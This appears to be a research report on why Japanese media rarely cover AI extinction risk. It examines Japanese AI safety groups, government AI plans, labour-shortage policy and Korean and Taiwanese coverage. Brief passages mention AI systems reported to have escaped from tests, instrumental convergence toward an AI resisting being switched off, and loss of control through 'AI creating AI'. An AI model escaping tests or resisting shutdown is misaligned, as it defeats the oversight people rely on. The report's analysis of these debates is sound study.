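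Reporters covering fraud or nuclear power can get what they need for a story without much help from campaigners. Coverage of human extinction depends more on people who make it their job to promote the idea, as the Center for AI Safety did with its statement of May 2023. The statement was one sentence long and had famous signatories, so a reporter anywhere could finish the story within an hour. Advocates also lobby politicians, and if the indexing hypothesis is right, reporters give a subject more attention once politicians have taken it up.

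### Japanese organisations and researchers

Koskinen's *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* is the most complete account of Japanese AI safety groups. Koskinen, a volunteer director of one of the groups, AI Safety Tokyo, is asking donors for $2.1 million for the field and so has a reason to stress how little money it has. The table gives Koskinen's estimates for 2026.

| Organisation | People | Money | Main work |
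|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute (government) | 31 staff | ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million) | guides, standards, international coordination |
| Shiba AI Lab | about 35 researchers | almost none | technical research |
| Independent researchers | about 25 | almost none | technical research, governance |
| AI Safety Tokyo | 6 board members | almost none | seminars, conferences, governance |
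| AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) | 6 board members | almost none | panel talks, raising awareness among researchers |
| AGI Hub | 4 board members | $1,250 a month for one employee | explaining existential risk to the public |
| TARA Tokyo | 3 part-time teaching assistants | enough for half a post | a technical training course |

About 25 more volunteers run student groups, translate texts and organise events. Outside the government's institute, the field has the equivalent of 2.5 full-time paid posts. AGI Hub is the only group on the list that works mainly on public awareness. Its one employee costs $15,000 a year, while an average mid-career researcher in Japan earns about $40,000.

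AI Safety Tokyo began in January 2023 as a reading group in Shibuya. The group says it wants to get academics, students and professionals thinking about AI safety, but it doesn't mention journalists. Much of its published material is in English, and Koskinen describes the wider community as fragmented, with mixed levels of English and Japanese. ALIGN would probably be more useful to a newspaper reporter on deadline.

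ALIGN's chair, Koichi Takahashi, leads a laboratory at RIKEN, Japan's largest research institute, and its directors in 2024 included Ryota Kanai, who runs the AI and neuroscience company Araya. *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024), a set of slides from June 2024, gives ALIGN's founding date as September 2024, although the group was already running webinars and study groups when Takahashi presented them. He said Japan had paid "relatively little attention" to AI's long-term risks and had focused on immediate ones such as bias, copyright and fake news. ALIGN had about 100 active members on Slack, and it aimed to make AI safety a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan within 18 months, by late 2025. Koskinen wrote in 2026 that AI's existential risks were still "almost unheard of" among Japanese politicians and the public.

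Takahashi was speaking at an event that any Japanese science reporter could have used for a story. OIST's *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance* lists a session on the "future prospects and dangers of AI" at a Yokohama conference centre. The video speakers listed were Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has also warned about loss of control. The programme also included a communications ministry official and Satoshi Kurihara, the Keio researcher who had written about "AI threat" arguments in 2021. The organisers hoped to attract members of the public as well as experts. There seems to be no record of how the newspapers covered it.

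### What the AI Safety Institute studies

The government's AI Safety Institute, which opened in February 2024, is the only organisation with the money and official standing to make existential risk a regular news subject. It describes its job as supporting the public and private sectors in the safe use of AI (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). Twelve ministries and agencies take part, along with five research and technology bodies, and its working groups cover healthcare, robotics, data quality and checks that products meet standards.

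The Japan AI Safety Institute's October 2025 report on the social effects of AI shows how the institute's method can leave out a speculative danger. Its contractor searched for terms such as "disinformation" and "work environment" and collected about 50 news reports, papers and other sources. It kept the 20 cases that rated highly for influence, likelihood and specificity to AI, and grouped them into 12 topics. None of the 12 is human extinction or loss of control. Extinction would get the highest possible rating for influence, but nobody can show its likelihood from past cases. However, the study covered only social effects, and the researchers warn that their list is incomplete.

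The institute's other publications have a similar emphasis. *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド(第1.20版) 概要* (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026), the summary of its evaluation guide, attributes the growing interest in AI safety to concern about misuse, mistaken use and inaccurate output. A task force report from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes two kinds of failure. "Unsafe AI" harms users and damages companies' reputations, while "safe but inconvenient AI" drives users away and costs too much. The institute wants evaluations that avoid both failures, which would hardly be comparable if the danger were extinction.

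Official events give reporters similar material. At a forum that the institute and the Cabinet Office hosted in Hiroshima in January 2026, the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's speaker had the theme "AI for people and progress" (GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center, *Report on Participation in the Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI*, 2026). At an AI safety symposium in October 2025, an economy ministry official began with Japan's weak position in digital industries (slides in 鶴岡, *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*, 2025).

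Koskinen thinks the institute is constrained because its parent ministry wants more investment in AI, and notes that several of the institute's leaders also work for large companies. The institute's executive director, Akiko Murakami, is an executive at the insurance group Sompo. Koskinen also says the institute has published no evaluations of the most advanced models and gives no grants. This may change under the AI Basic Plan, which, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026), calls for a stronger institute that carries out technical evaluations.

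Murakami does address very capable AI. The World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence* lists her and Bengio as co-chairs and names control and safety among the challenges. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) A reporter who wanted an official Japanese view on loss of control could therefore ask her.

### The 2023 conference

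The first organised attempt to interest Japanese researchers in the problem of controlling AI came from abroad. Conjecture, a British AI safety company, and Araya held the Japan AI Alignment Conference in Tokyo on 11 and 12 March 2023. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Conjecture wanted to explain the problem to Japanese researchers, suggest new research directions and let Western researchers hear Japanese ideas. The Long Term Future Fund, a charity, helped pay for the conference.

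The Japan AI Alignment Conference drew 65 participants (27 from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 online), although the organisers had expected only 30 to 40. Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* judged the event a success by its own aims. In a survey afterwards, 91% of respondents said they would recommend it to a friend, and most said it had left them with a sense of urgency. Participants set up a Slack channel that grew to nearly 150 members, some began translating texts, and Araya hired at least one full-time alignment researcher.

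The organisers also described several problems. The introductory talk was too fast and too technical. "Alignment" translated badly into Japanese, which made it harder to explain what a "misaligned" system would be. Some RIKEN researchers stayed away because RIKEN had its own event that weekend. Conjecture also found that Japanese participants tended to expect AI to live in harmony with people. A senior RIKEN researcher told the conference that controlling a superintelligence was obviously impossible, "but living alongside one seems possible".

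Conjecture concluded that the evidence fitted two futures. In one, a few bright students and companies would talk about alignment for a while without the field growing. In the other, the early conversations would spread and produce useful research. Three years later, Japan shows signs of both. Koskinen counts about 80 AI safety events in the past year, and Shiba AI Lab has presented work at leading machine-learning conferences. But the annual technical conference that AI Safety Tokyo started in 2024 moved to Oxford in 2026, partly because Tokyo had no funded organisation to keep it there.

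These events were mostly for researchers, not the public. AI Safety 東京's *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well* lists four goals: to show technical work to Japanese researchers, exchange ideas, build an international reputation and become the field's regular meeting. Press coverage was not among them, so a lack of coverage would not mean that the organisers sought it and failed.

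### Yamakawa's reasons

Hiroshi Yamakawa has thought about Japan's silence from the inside. Yamakawa chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit that promotes AI modelled on the brain, and is a researcher at the University of Tokyo and a director of ALIGN. He gave eight reasons why Japan "tends to be passive" about existential risk:

- Polytheism and friendly AI in animation encourage people to expect cooperation from machines.
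- People practise *sontaku*, guessing what their superiors want and holding back anything that might displease them.
- They prefer to discuss specific situations, such as how to write a regulation, rather than abstract possibilities.
- Policymakers favour "agile governance", meaning flexible rules that they can revise, which can delay action on long-term risks.
- Few people understand how fast AI is advancing.
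- A risk this large is hard to take seriously.
- Most of the discussion is in English.
- Other countries expect little of Japan, because it has little presence in AI technology or risk strategy.

This is an informed insider's judgement, posted without supporting data as a comment in an online discussion. It also concerns Japanese discussion in general, so applying it to newspapers requires a further inference.

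*Sontaku* became a household word in 2017, when critics used it to explain why officials had apparently done favours for people close to Prime Minister Shinzo Abe. In a newsroom or a ministry, it could discourage people from raising existential risk without any ban. A young reporter might guess that the desk editor will find human extinction silly and never propose the story. Because the editor never has to reject it, there is no record of a decision, and the explanation is almost impossible to test. The explanation also requires a superior with something to lose. A ministry promoting AI clearly has something to lose, but this is less clear for the Yomiuri, which has criticised the ministry's plan in its editorials.

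The preference for concrete cases has more support. The Yomiuri's October 2025 editorial was about faked advertisements and sexual images, and nuclear danger became a domestic story through a particular reactor and a leaking ship. A New York lawyer working in Tokyo had made a similar argument in the same discussion, Kadoi's *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan*. He thought the usual case for acting on a small probability of a very specific disaster would never catch on in Japan, but that people would accept a high probability of social disruption as a reason to gather more information urgently. Yamakawa wrote that he had taken the earlier discussion into account, so the two comments may not be independent.

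There are exceptions to the pattern. In 2024, for example, the Yomiuri and NTT made an abstract argument that the attention economy could lead to war.

### Japanese experts who reject the extinction argument

Some experts think Japan has its priorities right. Ichikawa (2025) argued this in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for the American think tank CSIS, by dividing AI risks into two types. "Real social risks" arise when the use of a technology conflicts with shared norms such as safety and human rights. They come with every new technology and become visible as it spreads. The other type is anxiety that today's AI will develop into AGI and threaten humanity's survival. According to Ichikawa, this anxiety is unique to AI and appears during the "hype" stage, just before a technology spreads through society.

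On this view, a country that is very anxious about AI may restrict its development in advance. Japan does not share this anxiety, so its government can rely on voluntary guidelines, deal with harms as they appear, and regulate particular fields such as self-driving cars. This would also explain why Japan has few AI risk advocates, since they would be promoting a worry that few Japanese people have.

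Ichikawa calls one group of risks "real" and the other an "anxiety", which assumes part of what is in dispute. The division also fits poorly with the timing of the September 2026 warnings, which came after years of widespread use and from people who could point to AI systems that had already escaped from tests. Ichikawa's claim that the Japanese are more optimistic about AI than Westerners conflicts with the Ipsos survey results. But the central point does not depend on optimism. A government with few AI specialists may do more good by tackling fraud and unsafe vehicles than by preparing for a system that nobody has built.

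Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, perhaps Japan's best-known AI researcher, objected on technical grounds in a 2015 bestseller on deep learning, arguing that intelligence and life are different things. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive and reproduce, he argued, but an AI system has only the goals people give it, so it has no reason to conquer anyone. In 2023 he became chair of the government's AI Strategy Council, which makes him an obvious source for reporters.

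Yamakawa (2025) disagrees on this point. *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals lead to some of the same intermediate goals, such as not being switched off. The dispute is about whether self-preservation has to be built in or can follow from ordinary goals.

In *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* (2024), a Japanese paper for a university in Niigata, Yamakawa wrote that people may be unable to control superintelligence and that humanity's survival could be at stake. He thinks research that treats such systems as tools to control has limits. His unusual alternative is to recognise them as holders of rights and have humans and machines adjust to one another, with brain-like AI as a go-between. In June 2025 he published a manifesto for "intelligence symbiosis" and later ran a signature campaign.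 The AI Alignment Network set up a chapter for this work in January 2026.

A reporter who asked Yamakawa about extinction would therefore hear that the risk is serious and that the remedy is friendship between humans and AI. An article quoting him would still count as existential-risk framing, but it would not sound much like the warnings from San Francisco, and a hurried editor might classify it as philosophy.

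### Have advocates changed the coverage?

The clearest example is the 2023 conference. The Japanese edition of *Wired* covered it and interviewed Kanai, so an event with a Japanese-speaking organiser did lead to an article. But *Wired* is a technology magazine, and there seems to be no sign that a national newspaper also covered the conference.

Foreign campaigners noticed Japanese researchers early. In the 2017 interview *Understanding AGI*, the American Future of Life Institute asked Yamakawa what he considered the greatest existential risk of the century. By September 2026 he, Takahashi and Kanai had been available for years, yet the Japanese reports known from that month relied mainly on foreigners, so having experts in the country was clearly not enough. Reporters may not have known about the Japanese researchers, or may have wanted people who had worked inside the companies concerned.

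Some material on AI risk has also been available in Japanese. In 2017, Nikkei's book-publishing arm published a translation of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about how AI could destroy humanity. A pseudonymous writer, bioshok3 (2024), wrote a long, free introduction in Japanese that covers rogue AI, misuse and competition between developers, and acknowledges that experts disagree. Koskinen says that decision-makers still don't have enough material in Japanese. That may be true of short briefings, but a curious journalist could have found the main arguments in Japanese.

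The book trade took more interest in 2026. *超知能は人類を滅亡させない* (2026), from the publisher Kodansha, promotes one book with the message that superintelligence will not wipe out humanity but will require people to redesign civilisation. Kodansha's *「AIで人類滅亡？ そんなバカな」と思っている人へ* (2026) recommends another to people who think "AI will destroy humanity? Don't be silly". The second book's endorsers include Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer who won a seat in the upper house in 2025. Even the publicity for the optimistic book is written for readers who have heard the extinction argument.

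A powerful person can make news without an advocacy group. Masayoshi Son's company SoftBank has invested nearly $65 billion in OpenAI. On 4 October 2026 he told an audience in Kyoto that superintelligence in the wrong hands could be extremely dangerous, according to *孙正义突然警告* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. He added that countries no longer had room to treat one another as enemies, because powerful AI models were a greater threat than conflict between humans. He also repeated his forecasts of enormous economic gains. "Wrong hands" suggests misuse more than a machine acting on its own, so the speech is a borderline case of existential-risk framing.

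Politicians can also give reporters a reason to cover AI risk without a campaign group. In February 2024, a team in the governing LDP outlined a law that would require developers of advanced AI systems to report to the government. Ichikawa believes the party mainly wanted to avoid criticism for having inadequate laws. Whatever the motive, reporters had a domestic proposal about highly dangerous models to cover. The law parliament passed in 2025 contained no penalties.

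Nobody seems to have counted how often Japanese politicians raise existential risk, or how many Japanese scientists signed the international statements of 2023 and 2025. Both counts would be fairly easy to do, since parliament's minutes are searchable online and the organisers published the signatures. Searching newspaper databases for the names of ALIGN's directors would show whether reporters ever quote them.

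### Which came first?

Scarce coverage may also be one reason there are few advocates. Students and donors who have never read about the danger are unlikely to join or fund a group that works on it. Koskinen lists low public awareness among the problems of the TARA Tokyo training course. Scarce coverage could also affect work inside government. The AI Safety Institute's researchers drew heavily on news reports, so a subject missing from the news was less likely to enter the institute's report, which reporters might then cite.

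This circle is only part of the explanation, because some obstacles to funding, such as long applications, do not depend on Japanese news coverage. Most of the money that the Japanese groups apply for is foreign, and Koskinen says people usually miss out on it because applications take too long, the odds look poor, they do not know the funders, or their plans are unclear. People close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 applications in 2026 and received only small sums for event venues.

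Japan also lacks a leading AI developer, which donations could not provide. The most newsworthy people in September 2026 were current or recently departed employees and executives of the companies building the most advanced AI, which are mainly American. A volunteer in Shibuya may understand the argument equally well, but has no such job to speak from or resign from. This could explain both the shortage of advocates and the foreign character of the coverage.

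If donors provide the $2.1 million, Koskinen expects the number of paid posts outside the institute to rise from 2.5 to 44 in 2027. That would be a rare chance to see whether more advocates lead to more coverage, provided that some of the people hired speak to journalists and there isn't another wave of warnings from California at the same time.

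## Do an ageing population and industrial policy explain the scarcity?

Japan's need for workers and its weak position in AI help explain why so much Japanese AI news is about adopting the technology faster. They explain the lack of extinction warnings less well, because US newspapers have given those warnings much more space even though the United States has far more money at stake in AI.

According to the argument from interests, a country with too few workers has a problem that machines might solve, so its government promotes them, its companies build or buy them, and reporters write about the results. If everyone is asking how Japan can use more AI, a warning that AI may become too powerful can seem beside the point, even if nobody tries to suppress it.

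### A shrinking workforce

Japan had 73.6 million people aged 15 to 64 on 1 July 2025, 200,000 fewer than a year earlier, according to the Statistics Bureau's *人口推計* (2025). That number peaked at about 87 million in 1995. People aged 65 or over made up a record 29.4% of the population in October 2025, and the Statistics Bureau gives a projection of 34.8% for 2040.

*2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）について* (2026), an estimate by the economy ministry (METI), projects that the number of people in work will fall from about 67 million in 2022 to 63 million in 2040. It projects no large overall labour shortage if there is heavy investment and if AI, robots and retraining reduce the need for labour. Even then, the ministry warns, Japan could have 4.4 million too many office workers, 2.6 million too few people in jobs such as factory work, construction and services, and 3.4 million too few who can put AI and robots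 to use.

The estimate also serves as an argument for the ministry's own policies. A June version, METI's *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について* (2026), projects that the economy will grow by 1.7% a year after inflation with active industrial policy and by 0.1% without it. Because officials built gains from AI in each industry into the faster scenario, a newspaper that reports the forecast will present AI as part of the solution.

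In one private forecast, whether Japan has too few workers or too many depends on what AI can do. Hoshino (2026), in *AIは誰の仕事を奪うのか* ("Whose jobs will AI take?"), a paper for the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, estimates that Japan will be short of 15.7 million workers in 2050 if AI does not spread, but will have a surplus of 13.4 million if both software and AI-driven machines spread widely. If only software spreads, the paper estimates a surplus of 8.2 million in some occupations, mainly office jobs, and a shortage of 5.5 million in others, such as care, construction and driving.

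The idea that AI will relieve the labour shortage is reassuring only if AI can fill the vacancies without also making most other workers unnecessary. Extinction warnings concern systems far more capable than filling vacancies would require. A journalist who thinks of AI as a replacement for missing care workers may never have reason to consider such systems.

### "Lagging behind" in AI use

The figures on AI use that The Yomiuri Shimbun cited in October 2025, including 27% for Japan, are out of date. They match the communications ministry's survey for the 2024 financial year. The ministry's annual white paper for 2026, *令和8年版 情報通信白書*, has newer figures.

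| People who had used generative AI | 2023 survey | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9.1% | 26.7% | 58.8% |
| United States | 46.3% | 68.8% | 75.6% |
| Germany | 34.6% | 59.2% | 75.6% |
| China | 56.3% | 81.2% | 93.6% |

Japan was still last, but the share of people who had used generative AI had more than doubled in a year, to 58.8%. That figure somewhat exaggerates the increase, because the survey included people aged 15 to 19 for the first time, and 92% of them had used generative AI. The ministry's survey company questioned 1,236 people in Japan online in January and February 2026, with 206 in each of six age groups. The 58.8% is a simple average of the six groups, so the teenage group counts as much as groups that span a whole decade. Among people aged 20 to 69, the figure was 52.2%, still almost twice the previous year's.

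In a draft of the AI Basic Plan, officials aimed to raise AI use to 50% of the population and eventually to 80%, according to TRT World's *Japan unveils plan to boost AI use to 80 percent of population* (2025). The public had apparently already passed the 50% target.

News agencies have tended to report these numbers as a race that Japan is losing. Kyodo's *Japan lagging in generative AI use with 26.7% adoption in FY 2024* (2025) began with the lag, although use had roughly tripled in a year. Jiji Press similarly reported the government's warning in the AI Basic Plan that Japan was falling further behind in AI development, even compared with smaller economies. The danger in stories like these is that Japan will move too slowly, whereas the extinction warnings are about companies moving too fast.

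### From household robots to "physical AI"

The government has promoted similar themes for almost 20 years. In *Innovation 25* (2007), the strategy that imagined a family with a household robot, Shinzo Abe's first government presented technology as a way to keep an ageing country prosperous. The 2015 robot strategy set a target of ¥2.4 trillion for the Japanese robot market by 2020. It also aimed to raise the share of people willing to use robots when caring for someone from about 60% to 80%, and the share willing to receive such care from about 65% to 80%.

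Society 5.0, a vision the government adopted in 2016, extended this approach from robots to AI. The name refers to a fifth stage of society, after hunting, farming, industry and information. Sensors would collect data from factories, roads and hospitals, AI would analyse it, and people and machines would act on the results. The AI strategy that followed in 2017 focused on productivity, health and care, and transport.

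Jan Krikke, a former Japan correspondent, argues in Asia Times that much of the Western debate about AI is about whether a machine might acquire its own goals and escape human control, while Society 5.0 treats AI as a service within a larger system whose goals people set. This could explain why loss of control has featured so little in Japanese policy. But it is an interpretation of official documents, and the Japanese public does not seem unusually inclined to see AI as a tool. In the 2026 white paper, 38% of Japanese respondents described generative AI as a machine or tool, compared with 46% of Americans and 43% of Germans.

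Before ChatGPT, these strategies contained little about risk. According to Ichikawa, Japan's 2022 AI strategy mentioned governance far less than comparable strategies from other countries. After ChatGPT, the government set up an AI Strategy Council, whose May 2023 summary of the issues dealt mainly with the risks of generative AI. Growth was no longer the only official theme, and reporters could take a list of dangers from a government document.

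### What the law and the plans provide on risk

As its name suggests, the 2025 AI Promotion Act is mainly about promoting AI. Under Article 7 in Japanese Law Translation's English version (2025), businesses are to try to actively use AI to become more efficient and create new industries. Under Article 8, citizens are to try to deepen their understanding of and interest in AI.

The cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan under this law in December 2025 and replaced it seven months later with *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The table compares how the three documents deal with risk.

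| Document | Risks it names | Main measures on risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI Promotion Act, 2025 | crime, leaks of personal data, copyright infringement | guidelines, studies of harmful cases, guidance and advice |
| First plan, December 2025 | wrong answers, bias, crime, over-dependence, privacy, copyright, false information, environmental damage, cyberattacks | a larger AI Safety Institute, tools for identifying AI-generated content |
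| Second plan, July 2026 | chains of malfunctions, unclear responsibility, effects on jobs, autonomous cyberattacks | regular review of the law, tests of the most capable models, information sharing in a crisis |

None of them mentions human extinction. In the first plan, ministers also gave a practical reason for dealing with risk, which was to dispel public anxiety so that more people would try AI. Safety was part of the case for adoption, which fits the argument from interests well.

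The second plan comes closer to the subject of control. It says that AI is becoming able to make and carry out decisions for organisations, and that "AI creating AI" is now possible. The plan presents this as technical progress, whereas TV Asahi described the same process in September 2026 as the way people might lose control. The plan also calls on developers to build "control functions" into AI systems and on Japan to lead international talks on governing the most capable ones.

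Reporters covering the September warnings had a recent government document about serious risks from advanced AI, and could have asked ministers whether those risks included extinction. So a lack of official material cannot fully explain why TBS and TV Asahi left Japan out of their reports.

The government also chooses which AI risks its surveys ask about. For the 2026 white paper, the communications ministry asked people in four countries about 11 risks, including leaks, crime, biased content and convincing fakes. Fakes worried the most people in every country. The option closest to existential risk was that a bad decision by AI might harm people's lives or property. The list did not include extinction or a permanent loss of control, so a newspaper article about the results would naturally leave them out too.

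### Care robots and the promised savings

Much of this policy is based on the promise that machines will make up for missing workers, and care homes are the best place to check that promise. The anthropologist James Wright followed a trial of three robots at a care home in Kanagawa, next to Tokyo, for his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). The robots were a machine that lifted residents out of bed, a furry seal called Paro, and SoftBank's humanoid Pepper.

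Staff stopped using the lifting machine within days, because wheeling it from room to room took time they could have spent with residents. Pepper led exercise sessions, but a care worker had to stand beside it and copy its movements so that residents would join in. One resident became so attached to Paro, a robot seal, that she refused to eat or go to bed without it. Another kept trying to remove its fur, so staff had to watch over the seal as well as the residents.

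Wright concluded that the robots tended to create work rather than save it. Wright studied only one home, and the machines date from the 2010s, so newer ones may do better. But a national survey of more than 9,000 care institutions, which Wright cites, found that only about 10% had introduced any care robot by 2019, after years of subsidies.

These results suggest that Japan's interest in care robots is based more on savings it hopes for than on savings already made. Hoshino also forecasts that care will be short of staff if AI software alone spreads. The second AI Basic Plan still lists long-term care among the fields where the government will promote AI.

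Disappointment with the machines would not necessarily lead newspapers to cover existential risk. A reporter who has watched care workers put a lifting robot away after a few days has a good story about wasted money, and may find it harder to believe that machines could take over the world. There seems to be no study of whether Japanese newspapers checked if the promised savings were achieved.

### South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore

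If ageing and industrial ambition make existential risk scarce in the news, the topic should also be scarce in the news of countries like South Korea. A fifth of South Koreans are 65 or over. In 2023 the country had about 1,000 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, more than twice as many as Japan, according to the International Federation of Robotics. South Korea also makes many of the memory chips used for AI.

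*How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (Kim and Jung, 2025) studied 56,468 South Korean articles about generative AI and 68,393 readers' comments on them. The articles came from 115 news outlets and appeared on Naver, the country's biggest news portal, between January 2023 and June 2024. Kim and Jung split them into about 1.8 million sentences and used software to sort these by topic.

The six largest topics were all about business or technology, including companies' use of AI, robots, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, and share prices. The coverage was split among many small topics, and these six made up only about 12% of the sentences, so they don't show what most of the news was about.

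Kim and Jung then took 22 risks from an earlier study of government guidelines and measured how closely the text on each topic resembled the definition of each risk. They used the cosine measure that Tanioka had applied to Japanese words and treated scores of at least 0.5 as meaningful. The table also shows which risks the South Korean government stressed in its guidelines.

| Rank | News articles | Readers' comments | Government guidelines |
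|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cybersecurity (0.58) | misuse (0.51) | data leaks |
| 2 | misuse (0.56) | industry disruption (0.51) | wrong answers |
| 3 | industry disruption (0.52) | governance (0.49) | privacy |
| 4 | governance (0.51) | jobs (0.48) | intellectual property |
| 5 | wrong answers (0.51) | data leaks (0.48) | bias |

"Misuse" here mainly means plagiarism and cheating. The 22 risks do not include human extinction. "Governance" covers both problems with human control over AI and technical matters such as whether systems work together, so its score is a poor measure of fear of an AI takeover.

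That fear did appear in the data. One reader wrote that ChatGPT brought to mind the film *Terminator* and imagined "a terrible world where machines overpower humans and keep them as servants". Kim and Jung give this as an example from a topic they labelled "cryptocurrencies and damages". Because their method can place fear of a machine takeover in a topic about cryptocurrencies, it is not suited to measuring existential-risk framing.

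An article advertising a security product may also score as high on cybersecurity risk as one warning about hackers, because both may resemble the definition of that risk equally closely. The published results combine all 18 months, so they do not show the shift in coverage from innovation to risk that the paper's title suggests.

South Korea's AI law goes further than Japan's. According to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, it places safety duties on the most powerful systems, meaning those that were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, use the latest technology and could seriously affect people's fundamental rights. This is some evidence that an ageing country with a large technology industry can still regulate advanced AI, though the law's test is harm to rights rather than a threat to survival.

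Taiwanese coverage fits the opportunity frame more closely. In a master's thesis, *When ChatGPT Took Center Stage*, Kung (2026) examined 988 articles on generative AI from four Taiwanese news outlets and found a story of technological optimism and national pride. The outlets often connected AI with Taiwan's competitiveness and its central role in chip supply. In Japan the equivalent themes are labour shortages and robots, so AI news in both places is partly about what the country needs or sells.

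Kung's categories covered both risks and benefits. The risks included false information, privacy and job losses, but the thesis's main findings do not include a figure for extinction or loss of control. A 2025 study by Edson Tandoc and colleagues in *Public Understanding of Science* is narrower. It examined coverage of "communicative" AI, such as chatbots, in 336 articles from Singapore's news sites, so it is of limited use for comparing coverage of robots, labour shortages or the most advanced systems.

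The Korean and Taiwanese studies support the idea that national economic interests influence what AI news is about. They cannot show that those interests make existential-risk coverage scarce, because neither provides a separate count of it. Kim and Jung's results might look much the same whether South Korean newspapers had published ten times as many extinction stories as Japanese ones or hardly any.

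### Interests and silence

The Japanese public is not enthusiastic about AI, and many people fear for their jobs despite the labour shortage. This weakens one answer that supporters of this explanation could give to the comparison with the United States, which is that a labour shortage matters more than profits because it gives ordinary people a reason to want AI.

Japan also might not lose by taking the danger seriously. A country that is behind in AI might catch up if the leaders slowed down. But a slowdown could hurt SoftBank, which has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Japanese manufacturers that sell equipment and materials for making AI chips. Companies' interests differ, so a newspaper would have to decide which of them counted as the national interest.

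The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Nikkei was already treating robots as routine business news in the early 1980s, when Japan's working-age population was still growing, so optimistic business coverage did not depend on a shrinking workforce. Japan's population and industrial policy changed little between August and September 2026, when television networks began including human extinction in their reports after American researchers and executives had started talking about it.

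Japan's economic interests probably affect coverage most after a warning is first reported. Labour shortages give Japanese reporters a steady supply of ministers, companies and care homes to write about, but a foreign warning does not. That would produce many articles about AI adoption and few about extinction, even if no editor decided that covering the danger was bad for business.

Newspapers can also disagree about what the country needs, as the Yomiuri and the Asahi did over nuclear power.
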